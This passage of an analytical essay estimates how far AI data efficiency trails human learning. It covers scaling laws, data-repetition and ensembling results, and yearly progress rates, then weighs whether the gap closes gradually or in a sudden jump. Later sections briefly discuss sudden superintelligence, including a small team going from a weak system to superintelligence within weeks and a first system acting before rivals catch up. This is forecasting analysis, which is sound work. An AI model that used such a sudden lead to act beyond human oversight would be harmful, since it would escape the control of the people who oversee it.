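Most of the annual factors above measure compute, but the largest gaps are in data, so the factors can't be used directly to convert those gaps into years. Suppose a better method cuts the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of r, and developers keep to about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the model and its training text each shrink by the square root of r. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, the text needed falls only 1.7x a year, and a data gap takes twice as long to close as a compute gap of the same size. If the method instead lets a model of the same size learn from fewer tokens, the text needed falls by the full 3x a year.

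### How much data a larger model can save

A larger model needs less text for the same loss, but only up to a limit, which follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law.

For a fixed amount of compute, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less text. The change lowers the size penalty, A/N^α, by α percent and raises the data penalty, B/D^β, by β percent. At the compute-optimal split, the two effects cancel out:

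α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. If N now grows without limit, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to 1 + β/α times its old value before the loss is back where it started. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that gives this loss, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving doesn't depend on A, B or the original loss, so it is the same for every compute-optimal model. It is 8.5x with Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and 7.1x with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents.

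The next table uses the corrected exponents to show how much of this saving a finite model would get.

| Model size | Reduction in text for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.1x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.9x |
| 100x | 5.3x | 19x |
| 1,000x | 6.3x | 160x |
| no limit | 7.1x | no limit |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel rounds the limit to about 10x. He thinks people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, so he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He also considers whether the brain's larger size explains the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumes that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. By the formula, a compute-optimal model that grew 20-fold would need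 about a quarter of the text, which explains very little of the gap.

The limit of about 7x holds only for a model that starts at the compute-optimal point. Developers train many current models on far more text per parameter, so these models have a larger size penalty to remove. For V4-Pro, the formula gives a saving of 8x if all 1.6 trillion parameters count, and 77x if only the 49 billion that process each token count. Neither figure is reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models that use all their parameters on every token. But even a 77x saving would only reduce the 250,000x difference in words between V4-Pro and a twelve-year-old to more than 3,000x.

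The formula also extrapolates a long way, and its constants belong to one way of training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got very different constants when they trained models on only 200 million tokens. They passed over the text 8 to 16 times and used strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages the model from memorizing. With N in billions, their losses followed

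L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The size exponent is three times the one Hoffmann and colleagues found, so loss falls faster as models grow but also levels off sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the size penalty is already below 0.04, so even an infinitely large model would be hardly any better. This supports Patel's view that size alone can't close the gap. However, the floor of 3.43 also depends on the method, and Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging the predictions of many models could lower it to 3.17.

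Very large models may also behave in ways that small experiments don't reveal. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training models with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, using unusually large adjustments to the parameters and heavy regularization (weight decay and other techniques that discourage memorizing). Such a model might perform badly until late in training and then start to generalize as people do. The essay presents this as speculation to be tested. Kim and colleagues found that heavy regularization did let oversized models keep improving, which fits part of the proposal, but their models showed no sudden change of this kind.

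### Yearly rates for data

Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data, and notes that they pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill. He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's outputs, he argues, but they can't see its training tricks, so data must be driving most of the progress. The short lag is indirect evidence, because competitors can also use published methods or discover the same tricks themselves.

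His experiment with J. Han gives better support. In it, newer training recipes cut the compute needed by 3.7x over six years. If that reduction is split equally between model size and text, the text needed fell by 1.9x, or 1.12x a year. If it was all in text, the text needed fell by 1.24x a year. Both figures come from small models.

Taken literally, the statistical fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggests that nearly all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 was progress in data efficiency. The constants in the NeurIPS conference version imply that better methods multiplied the effective amount of data by 3.5 each year, while the effective number of parameters hardly changed. Another version of the fit gives a yearly multiplier of 2.5 for data.

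But the fit gives a confident estimate only of the combined rate for data and size. It also can't separate learning more from the same text from training on better text, and Patel argues that better text explains most of the progress. Even with the high rate for data, the fit attributes to data efficiency only 5% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2, and 13% from the same Transformer to Gopher. The rest came from larger models and more text.

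Florian Dorner (2021) measured data efficiency more directly in reinforcement learning, by tracking how much experience programs needed to reach a given level of performance on tasks such as video games. He found that data efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, or improved by 1.6x to 5.3x a year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports. These rates may not apply to learning a language from text. They also exclude the imagined or replayed experience that some programs use to reduce the real experience they need.

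The BabyLM contest has limited entrants to 100 million words or fewer every year since 2023, but its winning scores don't give a yearly rate of improvement because the organizers have changed the training text and the tests between contests. In 2023, entries built on a design called LTG-BERT did best. In 2024, the winner combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. That year the organizers also found that entries using more compute tended to score higher, even though the word limit was the same for everyone.

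### Learning more from a fixed text

The simplest way to train a model on less distinct text is to repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares models trained on 84 billion tokens in total but with different amounts of distinct text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the rescaled score was 45.5 when all the tokens were distinct and 44.8 with four passes over 21 billion tokens. It dropped to 40.7 with 14 passes over 6 billion tokens and to 28.0 with 44 passes over 1.9 billion. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly. Repetition alone therefore reduces the distinct text needed by a factor of roughly four.

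Kim and colleagues looked for ways past this limit. Their baseline was a standard training recipe on 200 million tokens of web text, with well-chosen numbers of passes and parameters. Beyond a certain point, adding passes or parameters made the model worse at predicting new text because it was memorizing its training text. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting and tried ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. They measured data efficiency by estimating how much text the baseline would need to match the loss these methods reached.

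| Method | Loss with unlimited compute | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 3.75 | 1x |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29x |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17x |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the ensemble row also assumes infinitely many of them. The best gains from models that were actually trained were 2.09x with one model of 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75x with five. The baseline already used repetition, so all these gains are in addition to any from repetition.

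They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the gain stays about the same as the amount of text grows. V4-Pro's training text is 20,000 times longer, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold for frontier models.

Kim and colleagues also report a much larger gain of 17.5x when they gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6%, while a model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. But about half of the ensemble's improvement over a model trained on the same 4 billion tokens with the original settings came from repeating the text and updating the model after smaller batches. The same changes might also have improved the model trained on 73 billion tokens.

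An open contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), has since pushed data efficiency further. Contestants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In the version with almost no limit on compute, the first entry, on 26 February 2026, had a loss of 3.402. A day later, an ensemble of eight such models reduced it to 3.264, and by 7 March changes to the network, longer training and models that learned from one another had reduced it to 3.126. In the version limited to one hour on eight chips, the loss fell only to 3.295 by early March. By 19 March, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency, with an ensemble matching what a standard model would need a billion tokens to achieve.

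The standard model here trains on its text only once, so the tenfold gain includes the benefit of repeating the data and isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17x.

*q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), describes a way to build an ensemble for the same contest with less computation. Instead of training every model from scratch, they get dozens of different models from a single run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Raising it moves the model away from its current solution, and lowering it lets the model settle into another. They save a copy at the end of each cycle, and each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. They use a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets.

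| Method | Passes over the text | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10x |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12x |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9x |

The largest q0 run averaged 66.0% on three sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.4% for the eight separate models. Mandal and colleagues convert these scores into gains of 16x and 12.2x. Each test has a standard error of about one percentage point, so these gains are less certain than those based on loss.

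A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, close to what a twelve-year-old has heard. But a 12.9x gain only makes the system as good as an ordinary model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, and V4-Pro was trained on about 25,000 times as much text as that.

Two papers from October 2026 suggest that these methods haven't reached their limit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* reports a loss more than 0.15 lower than an earlier recipe for repeated text, with the largest gains at high compute. If Kim and colleagues' curve for ordinary training applies, a drop of 0.15 is equivalent to training on about 1.5 times as much text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that even the lowest loss possible with unlimited compute depends on choices that earlier studies held fixed, such as how much text the model processes between adjustments, so the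 floor of 3.17 is provisional.

Synthetic text is another way to get more from a fixed corpus. Yang and colleagues introduced a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining in 2025. A program finds pairs of related documents, and a model learns to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents on the same themes, which are added to the training text. They trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. At best, the synthetic text improved question answering by about 60% as much as 20 times more distinct text would have. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, this is equivalent to about 6 times as much text (20^0.6).

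The gains from synthetic text may partly add to those from ensembles. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrased documents lowered the estimated floor for ensembles by at least 0.12. Training on another model's imitations of the original text didn't lower it, which suggests that such training and ensembling provide much the same benefit. When a stronger model does the rephrasing, a fair comparison also has to count that model's training text.

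### What the savings cost

With up to about four passes over its training data, a model needs almost no extra compute to match one trained only on new data. Training on 25 billion tokens four times takes as many operations as training on 100 billion once and gives nearly the same result. Reducing the data further takes much more compute.

The q0 run with 256 passes shows how much. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the 6ND rule gives

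6 × 1.8 billion × 100 million × 256 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP

This is a minimum, because the network runs some of its layers several times and each copy also has to process its predecessor's predictions. At 12x data efficiency, an ordinary model would need 1.2 billion tokens to match the result. With 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 60 million parameters and take

6 × 60 million × 1.2 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP

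So q0 used a twelfth of the text but about 640 times the compute. The ordinary model might have to be larger than the rule of 20 suggests, but even if that model had 600 million parameters, q0 would still have used 64 times as much compute. A developer whose training compute grows 5x a year would need two and a half to four years to be able to make this trade without training on less text than it needs today.

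The training needed for each further gain also rises steeply. Going from 256 to 960 passes took 3.75 times as much training and improved data efficiency by only about 8%. Better methods can reduce the training needed, though. According to Mandal and colleagues, q0 matched the eight separate models after 56 passes instead of 256, so it saved as much data with less than a quarter of the training.

An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every model in it has to process each question. Distillation removes most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the outputs of eight models of the same size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Training time is harder to reduce. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that small batches work better on repeated text. Small batches leave less work to divide among chips, so adding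 chips may shorten training less than it does for ordinary models.

Training on imagined experience also replaces some data with computation. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside the simulation and learned to collect diamonds without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier programs that learned from 100 times as much data, but it had to compute every imagined step.

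The brain may also use more computation to learn from less data. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^15 operations for each word the child hears by the age of twelve. The q0 run used about 4 × 10^12 operations for each word of distinct text, a thousand times fewer. If the brain's data efficiency depends on all that computation, machines that matched it by using more computation would narrow the data gap but widen the compute gap.

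Developers have had little reason to make learning more data-efficient while new text was plentiful. Patel points out that they can spread a model's training cost over billions of conversations, so even very wasteful learning can be profitable. Their incentives may be changing, because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, by the estimate Kim and colleagues use, while training compute grows about fourfold a year.

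### Which gains can become yearly rates

The gains from the Slowrun contest don't give a reliable yearly rate. The tenfold gain in the three weeks to 19 March 2026 would compound to more than 10^17 in a year, but by June the best reported figure had risen only to 12.9x. Contestants made rapid progress at first because they could apply known techniques, such as ensembles and strong weight decay, to a problem that few people had worked on, and each technique can be introduced only once. Kim and colleagues' 5.17x figure and the result of synthetic bootstrapped pretraining don't give a rate either, because each is a single comparison with no earlier measurement on the same scale.

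Only the estimates that span several years can be converted, and they differ widely.

| Evidence on language models | Data efficiency, annual factor | Years to close 1,000x | Years to close 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, NeurIPS version | 3.5x | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, other version | 2.5x | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| Patel and Han's recipes, whole saving in text | 1.24x | 32 | 42 |
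| Patel and Han's recipes, saving shared with model size | 1.12x | 63 | 84 |

Dorner's rates apply to games. If data efficiency improved by 1.6x to 5.3x a year, closing the 13,000-fold gap between AlphaStar and a human player would take about 6 to 20 years.

The two fast rates for language models probably include a good deal of improvement in the training text, so the slow ones are closer to how fast learning methods have improved. But they come from years when developers had plenty of text and were mainly trying to save compute. The rate could rise now that more researchers are working directly on data efficiency.

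One way to include the recent burst is to count it as a one-time gain and apply a yearly rate to the rest of the gap. If a 13x gain carried over to the largest models, a 1,000x gap would shrink to about 77x. Closing the rest would take about 20 years at 1.24x a year and 40 years at 1.12x, compared with 32 and 63 years without the burst. At 2.5x a year, it would take a little under five years. The full gain would carry over only if developers can afford the extra compute and methods tested on 100 million tokens still work on trillions.

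## Ordinary continuation or sudden jump

The efficiency gap could close in bursts, like the first weeks of the Slowrun contest, or at a steadier pace. People who expect an ordinary continuation of past trends rely on three premises:

1. At past rates of progress, the gap between machines and people is only a few years wide.
2. Machine learning has made gains this large before, and they arrived without a visible break in the trend.
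3. The remaining work is of kinds that researchers already know how to do.

If all three claims are true, the gap should close through many improvements of the usual size. People who expect a sudden jump reject at least one claim, usually the third.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it covers in a single step. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one worth 100 years or more a large discontinuity.

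AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a quantity that was 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts the time that has passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step has had no discontinuity.

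For a quantity that multiplies by r each year, the size of the discontinuity is

ln(gain)/ln r − years since the last advance

The table leaves out the subtraction, which is small when advances come often. The last column gives the earlier rate at which each gain would be worth exactly ten years.

| Gain in one step | Years' worth at 3x a year | Years' worth at 1.3x a year | Worth over ten years if the earlier rate was below |
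|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.1 | 8.8 | 1.26x |
| 100x | 4.2 | 17.6 | 1.58x |
| 1,000x | 6.3 | 26.3 | 2.0x |
| 10,000x | 8.4 | 35.1 | 2.5x |

Whether closing the gap in one step would count as a jump depends on the same disputed rate of progress as the number of years does. At 3x a year, even a 10,000-fold gain overnight would fall short of a moderate discontinuity, while at 1.3x a year a 14-fold gain would be enough. The first premise also depends on this rate, since a 1,000-fold gap would take "a few years" to close at 3x a year but a generation at 1.3x.

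The ten-year threshold suits slow-moving technologies such as ships and bridges better than AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a threshold of two years of overall AI progress, which he equates with perhaps 400x in effective compute. He estimates a chance of about 10% that a new discovery will bring at least that much progress at once before AI systems can fully automate AI research.

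### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of transatlantic messages. It found at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress in 20 of them, and at least one worth a hundred or more in 15. Many of these jumps come from sparse or irregular data. Only 12 trends had a jump of at least a hundred years that also departed clearly from an established trend, and ten events produced all of those jumps. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

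Neither of the two AI trends jumped. AlexNet lowered the ImageNet error rate by less than ten years' worth of progress, and the rating of the best chess program never rose by ten years' worth at once between 1984 and 2018. This gives the second premise some support. But only two years of contest results came before AlexNet, so the earlier rate of progress is hard to establish. Both trends also measure performance, which can rise smoothly while the compute a program needs changes abruptly.

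Whether progress counts as a sudden jump can depend on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though their evidence on cost was weak.

A jump can also change the rate that follows it. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. If a new learning method had a similar effect, the old yearly rates would also underestimate how fast the rest of the gap would close.

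### Why both sides can claim the Transformer

The Transformer is the largest single efficiency gain anyone has identified in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the gain was 77x at 2017 levels of training compute and 352x at 2023 levels.

People who expect continuation can point out that this gain didn't disrupt the trend. Part of the gain arrived only as training runs grew, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes progress from 2012 to 2023 with one yearly rate. However, the formula for that rate assumes steady growth, so it would spread a sudden step over the surrounding years.

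People who expect a jump can use the same estimates. At 1.3x a year, the rate of the smaller discoveries, a 77x gain equals 17 years of progress, which makes it a moderate discontinuity. At 3x a year, it equals only four years. But the 3x rate already includes the Transformer, so measuring the gain against that rate understates the jump.

If one discovery supplied 352x of the total gain of 3,360x over eleven years, then extending that rate assumes another discovery of similar size about once a decade. One more would reduce a 1,000x gap to about 2.8x, which would take about four years to close at 1.3x a year. On a chart covering thirty years, this might look like ordinary progress, even though most of the gain came from a single discovery.

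The next such discovery would probably arrive more abruptly than the Transformer did. If researchers had found the Transformer in 2023, when developers already had the chips for much larger training runs, the first full-size run could have produced the whole 352x gain, equal to 22 years of progress at 1.3x a year. A scale-dependent gain appears more suddenly when there is more unused room for scaling at the time of its discovery.

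### Whether the remaining work is familiar

The 2026 LessWrong post that corrected LeCun's estimate of what a child sees also gives the most detailed defence of the third premise. It divides the gap into several parts and argues that each either has a known remedy or reflects an unfair comparison.

The first part is the prior knowledge that people bring to a new task and that machines trained from scratch lack. After its initial training, a large language model can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. The post takes this to mean that fast learning depends largely on what the learner already knows.

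Another part is the world model, an internal simulation that lets a learner predict the results of its actions and practise without taking them. Programs such as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 learn this way, but developers haven't yet built a general version for language models. When a language model learns by trial and error, it learns mostly from real attempts.

The post's author also points to the brain's size, but even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh as much text as a compute-optimal one.

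Finally, developers have had little reason to use some techniques while text was plentiful. In 2026 work that the post describes, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on patterns with no language in them, produced by random rules for updating a grid of cells. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also beat a model that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text.

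Familiar techniques can also save a good deal of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. It attributes the saving to a more compact way of relating tokens to one another, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic. None of these was a new paradigm, which in this debate means a fundamentally different approach to building AI. The comparison doesn't measure learning efficiency alone, because part of the saving comes from the lower-precision arithmetic.

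Among known techniques, the best ensemble improves data efficiency by 12.9x, synthetic text may improve it by up to 6x, and training on cell patterns improves it by up to 1.6x. If these gains multiplied in full, which is unlikely because they partly overlap, they would come to about 120x. That would reduce a 1,000x gap to about 8x and a 10,000x gap to about 80x. Larger models don't add a separate factor, because the ensemble already consists of models far larger than usual for so little text.

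World models and better prior knowledge would have to supply the rest, and nobody has measured how much they would save in learning language. The post's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that can keep learning in new situations. So the third premise is only partly established.

Even if the premise is right, it supports a continuation of past trends more for data efficiency than for compute efficiency, because the post's author expects most of the remedies to use more operations per example.

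### The case for a jump

Byrnes believes that language models lack the method that makes people intelligent and that no amount of extra training or engineering will supply it. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring, which together learn vision, language, movement and science. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

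In 2025 he guessed that an AI based on this algorithm could be trained and run at human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He put the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. If he meant a run like GPT-4's, his estimate is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 25,000 times less than Grok 4 used. A single jump of that size would equal 9 years of progress at 3x a year, or 39 years at 1.3x.

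Byrnes's guess is also 50 times less than the computation the brain performs in a lifetime at Carlsmith's central rate. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must do much less useful computation than that, or the machine must be more efficient than the brain. The guess isn't absurd, because the bottom of Carlsmith's range is low enough to allow it, but it depends on an unusually low estimate for the brain.

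Byrnes expects little warning before superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field. He thinks developers would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get there from a first version that does something clearly impressive. He estimates that the method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less, even without AI systems speeding up the research.

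The cortex is good evidence that better learning methods are possible, but much weaker evidence that the missing method is simple to implement or would be discovered all at once. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies, though he names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

Researchers have also tried many alternatives to the Transformer. A commenter on Byrnes's argument notes that several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, perform about as well but not substantially better, and takes this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. Another replies that the designs may have the same limit because they take the same general approach. The similar results fit either explanation.

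A missing discovery also may not come soon. The LessWrong post cites Yarrow Bouchard, who agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental but concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply it. In that case, the efficiency gap could stay open for decades and then close within a year or two.

### How a new method would first appear

Greenblatt's main objection to Byrnes is that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. Someone would first build an inefficient version of the new method, perhaps combined with a language model. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, but it would be useful for some tasks before it reached that level. A developer could run it on one of the large clusters that already exist. Greenblatt expects this to happen more than a year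 before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, and he expects the early system to automate large parts of AI research.

Byrnes replies that a version of the method with important parts missing wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so people would notice the method only when it was nearly complete. He also doubts that developers could improve an early version by adding imitation, which is how language models learn from human text. He argues that if Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation, it would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another's words and actions, and that a machine with far more examples could benefit even more.

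Another commenter appeals to evolution, which improves brains in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps. If the brain's method combines, say, 20 innovations, most of them should be useful before all 20 are in place. One reply is that engineers might not copy the parts in the order in which they evolved. If someone copies a modern steam engine piece by piece, for example, it may not work until the last piece is in. The commenter also accepts that one innovation could supply most of the benefit, so the evolutionary argument makes gradual progress more likely but doesn't rule out a jump.

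Both sides also cite Go. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach skilled human level and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that the second step would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if the developer chose the best model size at each level. He adds that Go programs spent many years in the human range before AlphaZero's predecessors passed it.

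Increasing effective compute by a factor of 30 to 300 can take years or days, depending on how much compute the method's first working version uses. If that version already fills the largest cluster, and effective compute grows 15x a year, the developer will need another 15 to 25 months. If it runs on one gaming card, the developer can use 30 to 300 cards. The gradual arrival Greenblatt describes therefore requires that early versions need a lot of compute as well as perform badly.

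In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes connects this dispute to the history of language models. On one view, which he loosely associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, people who start using a machine learning method soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with the available data and hardware. On another, each method has a long tail of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes believes the first. He estimates that efficiency has improved less than 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and thinks this supports his view. If a new method gets close to its best efficiency soon after it first works, its arrival will be sudden.

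He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and he says he hasn't checked whether image recognition is different. It is to some extent, because the first successful version was far from the most efficient one. The compute needed to match AlexNet later fell 44-fold.

Byrnes gives two reasons why his future method should improve faster than language models did. It would depend less on training data, so developers wouldn't have to spend years collecting better examples. It would also need little compute, so researchers could test many more ideas in the same time. The second reason assumes that even the early versions will need little compute, which Greenblatt disputes.

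### Forecasting a discovery nobody has made

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the need for a new paradigm wouldn't delay human-level AI by much. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer is nine years old, so he expects a discovery of similar importance in another nine. The same rule gives sixteen years for a discovery comparable to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

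His numbers fit a simple formula for the chance that a successor arrives within t years when the last such discovery is a years old:

chance = t/(t + a)

The chance of a discovery as important as the Transformer reaches 25% after three years, 50% after nine and 53% after ten. For a discovery as important as deep learning, it reaches 25% after a little over five years and 38% after ten. If the missing piece is comparable to the multilayer perceptron of 1967, an early form of neural network, the chance of finding it within ten years is only 14%.

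The method doesn't account for how close anyone is to a discovery, so it gives at best a rough starting point. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly. Much depends on how fundamental the missing idea is. He expects it to still involve neural networks, and probably deep learning, since the brain is itself a network of neurons.

Alexander also expects progress after the discovery to resemble earlier progress. As long as language models keep improving with scale, large developers won't risk much on alternatives. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and then progress will resume at about the old rate. Most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and developers have now done that.

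That last point shortens the delay, but it also makes a jump more likely. With the chips already in place, a method that uses compute much better than the Transformer would show its advantage in the first large training run. Alexander's argument is therefore a reason to expect progress to restart quickly, though not necessarily at the same rate as before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to any forecast of AI based on biological numbers. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of imaginary conversations with past forecasters. The first is with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the computation of a single brain to project that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky points out that Cotra's later forecast allowed for ten trillion times as much computation. He thinks one can predict that people will eventually solve a problem the brain has solved, but that almost nobody correctly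 predicts the date of a new invention until it is about two years away.

In the essay, Cotra's side replies that its estimate is a soft upper bound, because a new paradigm could only reduce the computation needed to build AI. Yudkowsky answers that if unknown methods will probably replace the current ones, the computation current methods would need is a poor guide to when AI will arrive.

The same objection applies to T = ln G/ln r. The size of the gap, G, shows how much better learning can get, since the brain already learns that efficiently. The rate, r, describes improvements to existing methods, apart from occasional inventions such as the Transformer. If closing the gap takes a different kind of invention, those improvements will never close it, and T doesn't measure how long closing it will take.

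The record since 2020 supports Yudkowsky only in part. Cotra's forecast looks too late, but Alexander mainly blames her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he also judges that events have supported her assumptions in most cases where contemporaries challenged them. Extrapolation has worked better than Yudkowsky's objection suggests, at least while the paradigm stayed the same.

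### Efficiency, capability and the leader's advantage

People who argue about a sudden jump often mix up three events. The compute or data needed for a fixed ability could drop suddenly, the abilities of the best AI systems could rise suddenly, or one developer could get far ahead of the others. Any of these can happen without the other two.

A more efficient training method affects the best systems only when someone uses it in a large training run. Suppose a method makes training 1,000 times as efficient and keeps this advantage at the largest scale. If effective compute already grows 15x a year, the method is worth 2.6 years of that growth. If algorithms improve only 1.3x a year instead of 3x, effective compute grows more slowly and the method is worth 3.7 years. The disputed rate changes the jump in efficiency from 6 years of algorithmic progress to 26, but it has much less effect on the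 jump in capability.

Capability could also jump without any unusual gain in efficiency. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently raises a language model by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the distance from an average person to the top sixth. He can imagine this rising to four to six standard deviations. The same increase would then take a system from average to beyond nearly every human expert, even though efficiency had improved by only a year or two of normal progress.

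*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast, continuous one. If AI systems came to do much of the research, for example, efficiency could improve faster without a sudden jump.

Whether one developer gets far ahead depends mostly on secrecy and cost. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the four-month lag that Patel reports between open and closed models amounts to a gap of about 2.5x. At that rate, a company that kept secret a method worth 1,000x in effective compute would extend its lead by more than two and a half years. If it published the method, as Google did with the Transformer, the whole field could gain at once, and no company would necessarily pull ahead.

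In Byrnes's scenario, training is cheap and researchers publish their methods openly. He estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups could then train a superintelligence. This would make it hard for any of them to keep a lead for long, unless the first system could act before others caught up. Greenblatt thinks the most extreme version is very unlikely. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 top-end chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

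### Observations that would favour each side

Some of these disagreements lead to different predictions that people can check before the gap closes.

| What to watch | Would favour continuation | Would favour a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Contests on a fixed amount of text | Entrants set records by combining many modest techniques | One new method gains 100x or more and keeps the gain in larger models |
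| First versions of a new approach | They need large clusters and improve over several years | One does something language models can't do, on cheap hardware |
| A general learner that takes up driving | A much larger version of an existing program succeeds | Existing programs fail at any size, and a new one succeeds after 30 hours of practice |
| Language models given more compute | They take on longer projects with less human help | They stop improving well short of running a business alone |
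| Efficiency after a new method succeeds | It keeps rising for years, as it did after AlexNet | It is close to its limit within months |

The LessWrong post gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person. Success would support the third premise but would not close the gap, because two years is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

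Steady progress in the meantime is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects the new method to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a gradual arrival, because the gradual view predicted that earlier systems would attract such sums, while the view that a small team would suddenly succeed did not. He thinks this should roughly double the odds of the gradual view, so someone who had considered the two views equally likely would now give the gradual one a probability of about two-thirds.

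## How the estimate changes when AI does the research

The formula T = ln G/ln r assumes that algorithms keep improving at a constant rate until the gap closes. But AI systems now do part of the research on their own successors. If this speeds up the research, the gap will close sooner than the constant-rate table suggests.

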